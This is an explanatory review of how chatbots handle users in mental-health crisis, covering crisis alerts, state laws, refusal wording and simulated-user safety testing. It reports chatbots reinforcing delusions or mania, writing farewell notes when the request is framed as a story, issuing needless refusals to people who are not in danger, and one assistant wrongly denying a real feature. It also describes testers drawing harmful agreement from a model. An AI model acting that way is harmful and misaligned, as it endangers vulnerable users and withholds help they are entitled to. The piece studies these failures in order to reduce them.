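If a user won't call a helpline, a product can alert someone the user knows. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults that the company began to introduce on May 7. The user names one adult in the settings, and that person has a week to accept. If ChatGPT's monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that may indicate serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with the contact themselves.

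Trained reviewers then assess the situation. If they agree the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text or app. The message mentions self-harm, encourages the contact to check in and links to advice on how, but includes nothing the user wrote. The review should filter out many false alarms, though OpenAI acknowledges that an alert may not always reflect what the user is going through.

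The feature protects only people who know about it. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that the reporter, her editor and several other users had never seen a notice about it. A colleague who opened a new account for the story didn't get one either. When the reporter asked ChatGPT's voice version about the feature, it replied that she might be thinking of another app, and confirmed the feature's existence only after she corrected it.

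OpenAI told NPR that the feature isn't available in voice conversations yet and that adoption has been good, but gave no number. It also said that ChatGPT may suggest setting up the feature when someone types about suicidal thoughts and serious distress. That is late, because the contact still has to accept the invitation. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, would prefer ChatGPT to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. A sign-up prompt would be an easy way to do this.

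People who have lived with suicidal thoughts may welcome being able to choose someone in advance, while they are thinking clearly. Members of peer support groups said they wanted this in focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside. But these people had already talked to others about their thoughts. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubts that a chatbot can persuade someone who has never told anyone and believes they are a burden.

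The chosen contact may also be part of the problem. In the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, distressing events in relationships set off 40% of the crises, and one respondent whose only support was a boyfriend turned to a chatbot because of trouble with him. An alert to that boyfriend might make things worse. Users can change their contact at any time, but someone in crisis is unlikely to think of it. Before sending an alert, ChatGPT could ask the user whether the contact is still the right person.

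### Clinicians who review alerts

Reviewers with clinical training can judge an alert better than a worried friend can, and they can phone the user themselves. Spring Health did this in a pilot of its wellness chatbot between September and November 2025. For two weeks, 125 adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression used the chatbot while a classifier, set to be very sensitive, checked for signs of self-harm or harm from someone else. Each alert went straight to the study's clinicians, who had to decide whether the participant needed a phone call or emergency help.

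*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* reports that ten participants (8%) triggered one alert each. Clinicians reviewed all ten alerts within two hours and found that none needed a call. Five alerts were for possible self-harm, but these participants had written about topics such as panic attacks, the death of loved ones or feeling like a burden, and none had expressed suicidal thoughts. Two alerts for harm to others came from hypothetical situations or nonviolent behaviour. The other three, for harm from others, came from general conflict or precautionary worries.

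The pilot shows that a small team can review every alert promptly, but it didn't test what happens when someone is in danger. The researchers had excluded people with suicidal thoughts in the past two weeks, people with serious mental illness and people already in therapy. No clinician had to deal with a participant who didn't answer the phone.

The number of alerts was surprisingly low for a sensitive classifier. Participants had a median of 157 exchanges with the chatbot, so ten alerts is roughly one per 2,000 exchanges. MindGuard wrongly flagged about 5% of safe messages at its most sensitive setting. The participants' low risk probably explains some of the gap, but the classifier may also have been less sensitive than the team intended. The ten reviews can't show whether it was, because they covered only conversations the classifier had flagged.

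Even this alert rate would be expensive in a large product. If 8% of a million users triggered an alert every two weeks, staff would have about 5,700 to review each day. At five minutes per alert, which is a guess, the reviews would take about 60 clinicians eight hours every day. Ordinary users might trigger fewer alerts, since Spring Health paid participants to use the chatbot for an hour a week. But a general product can't exclude suicidal people, and their cases would take much longer than five minutes.

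### Ending the conversation

Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Companion*, describe a system that stops talking to a user in crisis. Mind Companion is a speaking avatar that the Swiss team designed for therapy under a clinician's supervision. A language model sorts each of the user's statements into three categories:

- "Safe" includes past problems and conditions under treatment, such as schizophrenia that the user manages with medication. The conversation continues.
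- "Crisis" means suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm. The system ends the conversation immediately, shows emergency hotlines and stays locked until a clinician has reviewed the case.
- "Unsafe to interact" means active delusions, hallucinations or mania. The user gets a fixed message that talking to the AI may not be helpful at the moment, but can carry on.

The lock keeps the chatbot from making a crisis worse, but it also shuts out anyone the classifier wrongly flags. If the wellness pilot had used the same rule, its five self-harm alerts could have locked out five people who weren't suicidal, for up to two hours each. In a clinic without weekend staff, someone who triggers the lock on Friday night might have to wait until Monday. They would have the hotline numbers, but many people don't use them. A clinic should adopt such a lock only if a clinician is always on duty.

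The classifier is likely to misjudge some statements because it receives each one without the earlier messages that could change its meaning. It also runs while another model is producing the reply, so its result normally affects only the next reply. A user might therefore hear an ordinary answer to a crisis message before the lock takes effect.

Mind Companion's milder rule for delusions and mania, which allows these users to continue, is questionable because chatbots in the SIM-VAIL simulations gave some of their most concerning replies to users with psychosis or mania. Locking them out could also do harm, for instance if a paranoid user took it as proof of a plot. Alerting the supervising clinician while the conversation continues might be a better compromise. Kamber and colleagues had 11 psychotherapists judge the quality of the chatbot's replies, but their judgments can't show how patients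 react to either rule.

### What the law requires

New York and California require some chatbots to refer users in crisis to human help, under the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) covers the rest of New York's law, including reminders and fines.

| | New York | California |
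|---|---|---|
| In force since | November 5, 2025 | January 2026 |
| If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | The chatbot must have a protocol with reasonable efforts to detect this, and must refer the user to a crisis service | The operator must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer the user to a crisis service |
| Notice that the chatbot isn't human | For every user, at the start (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours in a continuing conversation | For anyone whom the chatbot could mislead; for known minors, also at least every three hours, with a reminder to take a break |
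| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Anyone whom a violation injures can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

Both laws cover companion chatbots, but they define them differently. New York's law covers only systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted emotional questions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. California's covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. ChatGPT could fit California's definition more easily than New York's, although a court might disagree. Both laws exempt chatbots that businesses use only for customer service, and a hospital chatbot that answers questions about knee surgery would probably fall outside both.

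A notification with a hotline number is enough to meet the referral duty in either state. Neither law requires a company to alert a relative, have staff review the conversation or check whether the user called. The man who had found a new home for his dog might get no referral, because the duty begins when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and he never did so openly.

From July 1, 2027, companies in California must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. A high number could mean that many users were in danger or that the detector raised many false alarms. The reports would be more useful if companies also had to include how many users contacted a service, though they would need a way to measure this that protects users' privacy.

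California has since passed stricter rules for children. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law on September 10. It is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. Lecher writes that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the text of the law, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, gives them a choice. If a company determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things:

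- notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless this could put the child in serious danger, and tell the child about it;
- give the child a quick way to connect directly to 988 or a similar helpline.

A company could therefore choose the helpline and not tell the parents, which may be safer for a child who is afraid of them. But if the company learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from discouraging children from raising health or safety concerns with a professional or another suitable adult.

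These duties start on July 1, 2027. Adam's Law also deletes California's current rules for known minors, including the reminder every three hours. The text gives no later date for this deletion, and California laws normally take effect on January 1, so the old reminder may lapse six months before companies have to provide the new periodic notices.

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, prohibits companies from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative work and, with conditions, for tasks such as keeping records. They must approve any treatment plan it drafts, and they may not let it make therapeutic decisions, talk to clients therapeutically or detect emotions or mental states. Therapists in Illinois therefore can't use AI to detect a client's distress,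 while New York requires AI companions to detect suicidal thoughts.

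## Distress caused by refusals, warnings and reminders

A chatbot can meet its legal duty to refer someone to a crisis service and still hurt them. A woman who told a chatbot she had set a place at dinner for her dead brother got a refusal and a helpline number, although she wasn't in danger. Most crisis alarms are false, so the same can happen to many others.

A fixed safety message hurts partly because the user has described something private and gets a reply that would have been the same whatever they wrote. The tone also changes from sympathetic to something like a legal notice, and if the product then closes the chat, the user can't explain what they meant. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) calls the result "abrupt refusal secondary harm" and compares it to being dropped without warning by a therapist, which professional ethics treats as abandonment. The article is a viewpoint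 with no new data, and its main example is one user's post on the Chinese social network RedNote. The user had felt completely understood until an automated safety warning interrupted the conversation, and then felt isolated and helpless.

### A study of refusals in mental-health support

The most detailed evidence comes from *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 53 people in the United States in August 2025. Thirty-two used chatbots for mental-health support, and 21 were professionals such as therapists, psychiatrists and peer support specialists. Only 13 of the 32 users had received a refusal themselves. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it declined outright or steered the user to another topic.

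Participants read scenarios in which a chatbot refused someone who wanted support, then rated the psychological effect from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 meaning neither. The average rating was 3.64 among users (slightly harmful) and 4.07 among professionals (close to neutral). Across both groups, the average was 3.49 for effects in the first minutes and hours and 4.07 for effects in the following days, weeks or months.

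These averages are rough because individual ratings varied widely, and with so few people the gap between users and professionals could easily be due to chance. Users also got scenarios that matched their own chatbot use, while professionals got random ones, so the two groups were partly judging different refusals. The long-term ratings are predictions, because the team didn't follow anyone for weeks after a refusal.

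The scenarios also lean towards bad experiences, because they come from Reddit and the news, and people rarely post about a refusal that helped them. Tang and colleagues kept 11 articles and 7 posts out of 2,791 search results and condensed them into seven scenarios. Given that slant, an average close to the midpoint is milder than one might expect. They acknowledge that their study can't show how often refusals do harm, that the participants were volunteers who may have had unusually memorable experiences, and that the sample covers only one country and a limited range of mental-health needs.

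### From expectation to aftermath

The team then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. They concluded that a refusal has five phases: the expectations a user already has, the moment the refusal appears, its wording, the referral that comes with it, and what the user does afterwards.

One man had come to think of ChatGPT as a friend, partly because of newspaper articles, and was furious when it wouldn't discuss something. Seeing the chatbot as a tool didn't fully protect people, though. Another man felt "kind of betrayed" when it wouldn't help him in an online quarrel, even though he knew it was a machine with safety rules. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found a clearer difference in posts by people who had lost a chatbot companion. Those who described it as a partner or relative wrote about grief and heartbreak, while those who treated it more like a product were mostly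 frustrated with the service. The comparison is loose, because losing a companion is much worse than a single refusal.

When the refusal appeared, users often felt that the chatbot had misread them. One man mentioned that a single drink makes him tired now that he's older. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice, and he began to worry about what might happen to the information he had shared. The professionals pointed out that a clinician would ask a question first. One said that if someone asked where to get an illegal drug, she would want to know what the person hoped to gain, since the reason might be unexpected, such as a landlord who would accept the drug instead of rent.

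A woman who used ChatGPT for companionship felt shame the first time it declined outright. She thought redirections might seem gentler to newcomers, but found them worse over time because the stock phrases were hidden in what looked like a normal reply. She came to prefer plain refusals, since she could at least tell that something she wrote had set off a safeguard. This is a problem for OpenAI's safe completions, which can give a partial answer instead of a refusal. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) says a similar style, "partial compliance", creates the illusion that the chatbot has complied. One user's preference can't settle which style is better, but a chatbot can be gentle while saying openly that it is leaving something out.

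Referrals went badly when the user couldn't follow them. Suggestions such as taking a walk upset the same woman, who is disabled. She also distrusted the 988 crisis line because a call can lead to a police visit. American crisis lines may send emergency help without the caller's consent if they detect imminent danger, so a chatbot should take this worry seriously instead of repeating the number. The professionals still generally favoured referral, because nobody can predict how a person in crisis will react to an AI's advice. One conceded that giving only a crisis number might feel as if the AI were hanging up.

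Some users later saw benefits. The man who had been furious decided ChatGPT had been right to tell him to get help. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, so he could act on the advice. He also said that he realised he was getting too worked up when ChatGPT shut him down, and that he then started to feel better. The man with the online quarrel accepted the refusal but still felt that nobody could help him. Another user switched to Gemini, which could defeat the purpose of a refusal if the second chatbot has weaker guardrails.

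### Reminders that a chatbot isn't human

New York's law requires reminders that a chatbot isn't human to also state that it can't feel human emotion (Higley, 2026, *Ask the expert*). Lawmakers hope this will keep users from becoming too dependent. But in February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that such reminders may not work and could do harm.

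Their first objection is that people who are attached to a chatbot usually know it is an AI. The two had earlier studied users of Replika, an app openly sold as an AI companion, and found that people formed friendships and romances with it anyway. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this research analysed 582 Reddit posts about mental health by people who had chosen to write them, so it can't show how common such attachment is. The research does show that knowing a chatbot is an AI doesn't always prevent attachment.

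Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think reminders could encourage people to confide in chatbots. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports their argument that people tell chatbots private things because software won't judge or tease them, and that confiding deepens attachment. Shibuya (2026), in *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, offers some support from a survey of 2,400 people. One group strongly perceived AI as non-human and found its answers similar to their own thinking. Their odds of having disclosed something deeply personal were 11 times those of the baseline group. This comparison can't show which of the two perceptions mattered, or whether either caused the disclosure.

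The two objections are hard to reconcile. If users already know that the chatbot isn't human, it is unclear why reminding them would make them confide more.

The researchers worry that reminders could sadden users, and this could happen even to users who already know they are talking to an AI. A widow knows that her husband is dead, but a stranger's remark about it can still upset her. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), one participant told her chatbot that she felt sad to be talking to an AI because she seemed to have nobody else. A notice every three hours could keep reminding her of that. The researchers' most extreme fear is that a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts in an isolated person who wants to be with the chatbot. They cite the final message of one young person who died, but a single case can't show that a reminder would have played any part.

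Laestadius said in an interview for *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* (Kokal, 2026) that some Replika users had described feeling suicidal after the chatbot behaved erratically. This suggests that breaking the illusion that a chatbot is real can be dangerous for some people, although erratic behavior is very different from a one-line reminder.

There is also a reasonable case for reminders. An expert panel of the American Psychological Association encourages developers to include them. Laestadius grants that people can know a chatbot isn't human and still feel it is slightly sentient, and a reminder might weaken that feeling. *Tool or Companion?* argues that simulated empathy may gradually change how users see other people and sources of support, though part of this argument is still hypothesis. Reminders might also matter more for young children and people losing touch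 with reality, who may not be sure what they are talking to.

Some chatbots claim to be real. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) describes a Character.AI user who found it upsetting to know the chatbot was artificial, because such claims had made them long for it to be real. Laestadius agrees that a chatbot should never lie about what it is, so the dispute is mainly about repeated reminders that the user didn't ask for.

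No published trial appears to have tested regular reminders that the user is talking to an AI. The closest evidence comes from two experiments on anger and venting that varied whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a human. Neither experiment tested reminders at intervals, and the participants had no existing attachment to the chatbot.

Laestadius says it is hard to get ethical approval for such research on people in crisis, and that the chatbot companies hold the most useful data. A company could still run a test with ordinary users. New York's three-hour interval between reminders is a maximum, so the company could randomly assign some users to get their reminders earlier, at a natural pause, and compare how lonely each group feels a month later. It would need to report results for the heaviest users separately, because only people still talking after three hours have to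 get a second reminder, and an average over all users could hide the second reminder's effect on them.

### Experiments on content warnings

Researchers have much more thoroughly tested content warnings, which are notices that upcoming material may bring up painful memories or emotions. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined the results of 12 studies, most of which randomly assigned people to see a warning or not.

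The number of studies in the table comes from APS's *Caution*, and the effect sizes come from Life in Mind's *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, which summarises a 2022 draft of the analysis. The effect size *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

| Outcome | Studies | Effect of a warning (*d*) | Plausible range |
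|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety before seeing the material | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Distress after seeing it | 9 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Avoiding the material | 5 | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Understanding the material | 3 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

An effect of 0.43 means that the average person who saw a warning was more anxious before seeing the material than about two thirds of those who didn't get a warning. Once people had seen the material, the warning made practically no difference to their distress. Bridgland and colleagues also found that warnings sometimes made people more likely to look at it.

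Many people misjudge what warnings do. In *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, 60% of students correctly expected a warning to make them more apprehensive, but 48% also thought it would lead them to avoid the material. The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings* reports that young people often say they want warnings before content about self-harm. That is a reason to ask them how the warnings help, but users' approval doesn't prove that a warning protects anyone.

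According to the Mental Elf, most of the studies lasted a single session and measured immediate reactions, mainly in Western adults who weren't patients. The researchers wrote for Heterodox Academy that the studies had over 7,000 participants and that nearly all the samples included trauma survivors. The results therefore apply to some people with painful histories, but they may not apply to children or to people in the middle of a crisis.

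For chatbots, these experiments are most relevant to replies that begin with "this may be upsetting" before explaining a scan or the risks of an operation. Such a warning probably adds some dread and little protection, though the dread may be brief if the explanation follows at once. The meta-analysis didn't cover asking patients whether they want a short overview or the full details, which differs from a warning because their answer changes what they read. Its findings are also less relevant to refusals and to reminders that a chatbot is artificial, since neither prepares the user for distressing material.

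Bridgland and colleagues note that warnings typically tell people they may feel distressed but not how to reduce the distress. A chatbot could try to reduce it by offering to go through a scan report one finding at a time, but nobody knows yet whether this would help.

### Wording a refusal better

The best way to avoid distressing the bereaved woman is not to refuse at all, since nothing she wrote called for a limit. But needless refusals are hard to avoid, as the rise in blocked replies under the revised clinician-written rules showed. When a limit is necessary, its wording can still affect how much distress it causes.

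In an experiment with about 600 people, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that people judged refusals less harshly when they came with an explanation. The number of refusals made no clear difference overall. The experiment measured people's opinions of the refusals, which may differ from how distressed they felt. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, the conversation stalls and the user escalates or leaves.

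The table lists the main proposals and the kind of evidence behind each.

| Proposal | What the chatbot would do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| State limits early | Explain what it can't help with before the user confides in it | Opinions of users and professionals in interviews |
| Ask before refusing | Check what the user meant | Opinions of users and professionals in interviews |
| Explain the refusal | Give the reason in ordinary words | An experiment on people's opinions of refusals |
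| Don't blame the user | Present the limit as the system's own | Preferences of some users in interviews |
| Don't repeat the refusal | Acknowledge the user's response and suggest something else | A finding that repetition fails, but no test of the alternative |
| Offer a choice | Ask, for example, whether the user would rather call or text a crisis line | A suggestion from interviews and an argument from counselling practice |

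Ni and Yang combine most of these proposals in their Compassionate Completion Standard. It has ten steps, from explaining the safety rules at the start to inviting the user back at the end. They present it as a hypothesis for others to test. Ten steps are too many for someone in immediate danger, and some of the sample wording is questionable. One line offers to continue "within what's safe for both of us", which implies that the chatbot could also be hurt.

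*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) advises developers of companion chatbots for teenagers not to imply that the AI has needs the user must satisfy. By that standard, one professional's suggestion in the Carnegie Mellon interviews is risky. She proposed that a chatbot later ask users whom they had called, because people who value their relationship with it wouldn't want to disappoint it. A follow-up question may be useful, but it shouldn't rely on making users feel guilty.

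Developers can also reduce the harm beforehand by not making the AI act as if it wants a relationship. In an experiment lasting several weeks, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that AI which behaved this way made users more attached to it and sadder when conversations ended. Those conversations ended normally, but a refusal would probably hurt such users more too.

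To see how the wording could change, imagine that a woman recovering from an eating disorder writes: "I had dinner with my family for the first time in months and I feel disgusting. How little can I eat tomorrow to make up for it?" The chatbot shouldn't give her an amount. A harsh refusal might read:

> "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. This request may violate our policy on self-harm. If you are struggling, please contact a qualified professional."

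The next version keeps the same limit:

> "I won't suggest an amount, because eating less to make up for tonight could make recovery harder. That's a limit on what I help with, and you did nothing wrong by telling me. You sat down to dinner with your family for the first time in months, and now you feel awful about it. We can talk about tonight, or I can help you write to someone who knows what you've been going through. Which would you prefer?"

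The new reply states the limit in its first sentence, so she doesn't have to work out whether the chatbot has refused. The reason it gives is about her recovery, not the company's policy. It also repeats what she said about the evening, which a fixed message can't do, and its tone doesn't change when the safeguard takes effect. Clinicians should still review wording like this before patients see it.

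If she asks for an amount again, the chatbot should refuse again without repeating the paragraph. It could write, "I still won't give you a number. What's the hardest part of tonight?" If she mentions feeling faint or wanting to die, it should stop discussing dinner and help her get urgent help.

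## Testing with simulated users before release

Clinicians can approve a fixed refusal before any patient sees it, but not the replies a model will write in future conversations. Developers therefore test chatbots on users simulated by other language models. No real person suffers when the chatbot makes a mistake, and developers can repeat a difficult conversation after trying to fix the problem.

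### The procedure

1. Write patient profiles with clinicians. Suppose a hospital is testing a chatbot for people who are waiting for biopsy results. One profile might describe a man of 58 who writes short messages, jokes when he is afraid and mentions that he has stopped eating only if the chatbot asks how he is coping. Other profiles should describe people who are upset but safe, so that the test can also catch needless alarms.
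2. Run conversations of many turns, and run each one several times, because the same message can get different replies. If a chatbot makes a dangerous mistake in one conversation out of 1,000, the hospital needs about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it even once.
3. Score the conversations against defined behaviours. Whether the chatbot was "caring" is too vague. Two people are more likely to agree on whether it asked about the user's safety, or claimed to know a result it couldn't see. An LLM judge usually does the scoring, since clinicians can't read thousands of conversations.
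4. Check the judge against clinicians. Several clinicians score the same sample without seeing the judge's answers, and the developer compares the judge with them and the clinicians with one another. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a test in which experts also rate the scenarios and the simulated conversations, and the judge scores the same material repeatedly to measure how much its answers vary.
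5. Repeat the test after every change. October Health, a company that offers AI companions, reruns its test whenever it updates a model, changes a prompt or modifies the system.

Some profiles should give only indirect signs of trouble. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on a test by the company Mpathic, for which 50 clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. Chatbots generally handled explicit suicide risk better than unclear cases. In a separate test on eating disorders, they missed important signs when users presented them as dieting or fitness.

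The hospital should also test the finished product, including its system prompt. *Please Reach Out* (Benson, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that a model told to adopt a fictional persona recommended human help much less often to users who disclosed symptoms. A company that gives its chatbot a name and a life story may therefore get worse results than tests of the plain model suggest.

### Why single messages aren't enough

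Many tests send the chatbot one message and grade the reply. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) did this for six kinds of crisis: suicidal thoughts, self-harm, acute anxiety, violent thoughts, substance misuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking. They selected 2,046 test messages from more than 239,000 in 12 public collections. Five models answered each message three times, and an LLM judge rated the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

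GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 rarely gave harmful replies, while GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast gave them much more often. Model size alone can't explain the difference, because GPT-5 nano is the smallest model in its family. All five models handled indirect signs of danger poorly and relied on stock phrases. Messages about self-harm and suicidal thoughts got the most worrying replies.

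GPT-4o mini, itself one of the five models, labeled each message by type of crisis, and the judge received that label along with the message. A wrong label could therefore have distorted the scores by leading the judge to rate a reply for the wrong type of crisis. The team also chose the judge partly by how often its ratings came within one point of the experts' ratings, which is a lenient standard on a five-point scale. A judge that rated every reply 4 would count as agreeing with every expert who gave a 3, 4 or 5.

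Single-message tests also can't detect harm that builds up over a conversation. Suppose a user with bipolar disorder describes a business idea, and the chatbot calls it promising. The plan grows over the next ten messages, the chatbot stays encouraging, and the user then mentions having slept three hours since Sunday. Tested alone, that last message would probably get a reply expressing concern. In the full conversation, the chatbot also processes its own earlier enthusiastic replies and may continue in the same tone.

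In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) argue that tests should assess the whole conversation and record when it starts to go wrong. They cite Psychosis-Bench, which uses 12-turn scenarios and a judge that tracks whether the chatbot confirms a delusion, helps with something harmful or suggests getting help. They also cite a 40-turn test, published by OpenAI in October 2025, in which the August version of GPT-5 gave fewer good replies as the conversation grew longer, while the October version was more stable.

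Even 40 turns is short compared with the cases that worry clinicians, which can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Developers could run a few very long conversations alongside many short ones to check whether results from the short ones hold as a conversation continues.

### Transluce's test of 77 model variants

In August 2026 Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies AI behaviour, published a much larger test. In it, 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania talked to 77 model variants, which eight developers had released between May 2024 and July 2026. This produced more than 50,000 conversations, averaging about 20 messages each. LLM judges then checked the conversations for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of these behaviours have well-understood effects on people in crisis, and the other half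 are less clear-cut.

The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped users connect with other people. Transluce could give every model the same user profiles, so differences between users are unlikely to explain such a large improvement. But rates among the newest models still reached 36%, so a developer needs the result for the particular model it plans to use. The percentages also don't measure how often these failures happen in ordinary use, because Transluce designed many of the simulated users as difficult cases.

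Many of the remaining failures happened when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. A user might describe losing her job and saying goodbye to her friends, then ask for help with a short story about a woman doing the same. Recent models often wrote such stories, and a few still helped with farewell notes. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly occur in the same reply, for instance when a chatbot urges the user to seek support but still writes the text. Older models were more likely to write it without expressing concern.

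Transluce also compared the companies' apps with their APIs, which let other software send messages to a model. Most testers use an API, but most of the public uses an app. Apart from showing banners with crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer. API tests may therefore be a reasonable guide to how current apps reply, with exceptions such as the Claude models that replied better about suicide with claude.ai's system prompt.

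Transluce could test the oldest models only through the API because the companies had removed them from their apps. Those apps may have had safeguards that the test didn't include, so the improvement for app users may be smaller or larger than the measured improvement.

### DistressBench

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the right help a chatbot gives. The researchers work for Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide, self-harm and related distress. The user sends one message in 299 of these conversations and three in nearly all the others.

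Each conversation has its own checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria. A language model drafted most of the checklists. Clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria, added many of their own, and weighted each criterion from 1 to 20 by importance. Three LLM judges vote on whether the chatbot's final reply meets each criterion. If a reply meets criteria weighted 18 and 12 but misses one weighted 10, it scores 30 out of 40, or 75%.

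Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest of the 25 models, at 88.4%, and the median score was 71.4%. Replies by clinicians scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the checklist while writing. The table gives the results for each kind of criterion.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid shaming or lecturing the user | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid dangerous suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
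| Show empathy without flattery | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the distress and its type | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give suitable crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Offer practical steps to reduce distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Explain that the chatbot isn't a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The last row is less alarming than it looks, because the drafting model put a disclaimer criterion in every checklist and clinicians gave these criteria only about 5% of the total weight. The result for practical steps is more worrying, because specific suggestions made real people feel better in the University of Manchester's experiments.

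The most widely reported result was that in 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising a crisis, it missed at least one step that clinicians wanted for getting the user help. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) described this as a frequent failure to refer users to resources. That description is too strong, because a reply could recommend calling a friend and still count as a failure if the checklist asked for a particular crisis service.

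Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these incomplete conversations. The chatbot had suggested some kind of human help in 94.5% of them, though in 18% the final reply didn't mention any. So out of every 100 conversations in which a model recognised the crisis, about 35 lacked a step, about 6 had no referral in the final reply, and about 2 had no referral anywhere.

These figures exclude conversations in which the model didn't fully recognise the crisis, about a third of those with both kinds of criteria. Some of these cases may reflect disputes over wording. Clinicians disagreed more about recognition than about anything else on the checklists, partly because the instructions didn't specify whether a reply had to name the danger or could just act on it.

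DistressBench's and Transluce's results are consistent because the two mostly measure different things. Transluce found a large fall in harmful behaviour, and the median model in DistressBench avoided dangerous suggestions 94.5% of the time. But a chatbot can stop encouraging delusions, start mentioning a helpline and still omit the step that a particular user needs. DistressBench also can't show whether referrals have improved since 2024, because it mainly compares recent models with one another.

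### When a newer version scores better by replying more often

DistressBench also shows why developers should examine results closely after each update. Claude Fable 5 scored 69.4% and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 71.6%. But Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts, compared with 1.7% for Fable 5.1, and each empty reply scored zero. In the 668 conversations that both versions answered, Fable 5.1 scored 72.6%, lower than Fable 5's 74.9%.

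Fable 5 most often returned blank replies when users became increasingly angry or panicked. It did so in 34.2% of those attempts, compared with 0.8% of attempts about suicide planning. A test that counts any refusal as safe would have treated every blank reply as a success. A filter appears to have caused the blank replies, but Rein and colleagues couldn't determine whether it belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access the model. People who use Claude's own app may not encounter it.

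### Are the simulated users realistic?

A language model playing a patient often explains the patient's feelings clearly and in full sentences. Someone in real distress may write "cant do this", stop replying for an hour and return with a question about laundry. If simulated users disclose danger too readily, the chatbot will seem better at detecting it than it is.

To make its simulated users more realistic, Transluce obtained anonymised patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic had found by scanning real chats. The companies did not share the chats themselves. The patterns are probably the best information available to an outside tester, although they came from the companies being tested. Transluce has published a dataset of them and the template for its agreements with the companies, so others can examine the arrangement.

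DistressBench fixes the user's messages in advance instead of simulating them. Every model gets the same words, which makes comparisons fair, but the user can't react to the replies. If a chatbot asks whether the user is alone, the next message may ignore the question. Simulated users can answer, but their answers depend partly on the model that plays them. In the Nonviolent Communication experiment, simulated users played by one model were far harder to calm than those played by the others.

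People can also play the users. For a separate part of DistressBench, trained testers tried to draw harmful behaviour from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite over about 40 exchanges. They succeeded in 18 of 20 conversations, most often by getting it to agree with them when it should have intervened. This shows what a persistent person can get one model to do, but not how often such conversations happen.

### How judge errors distort the result

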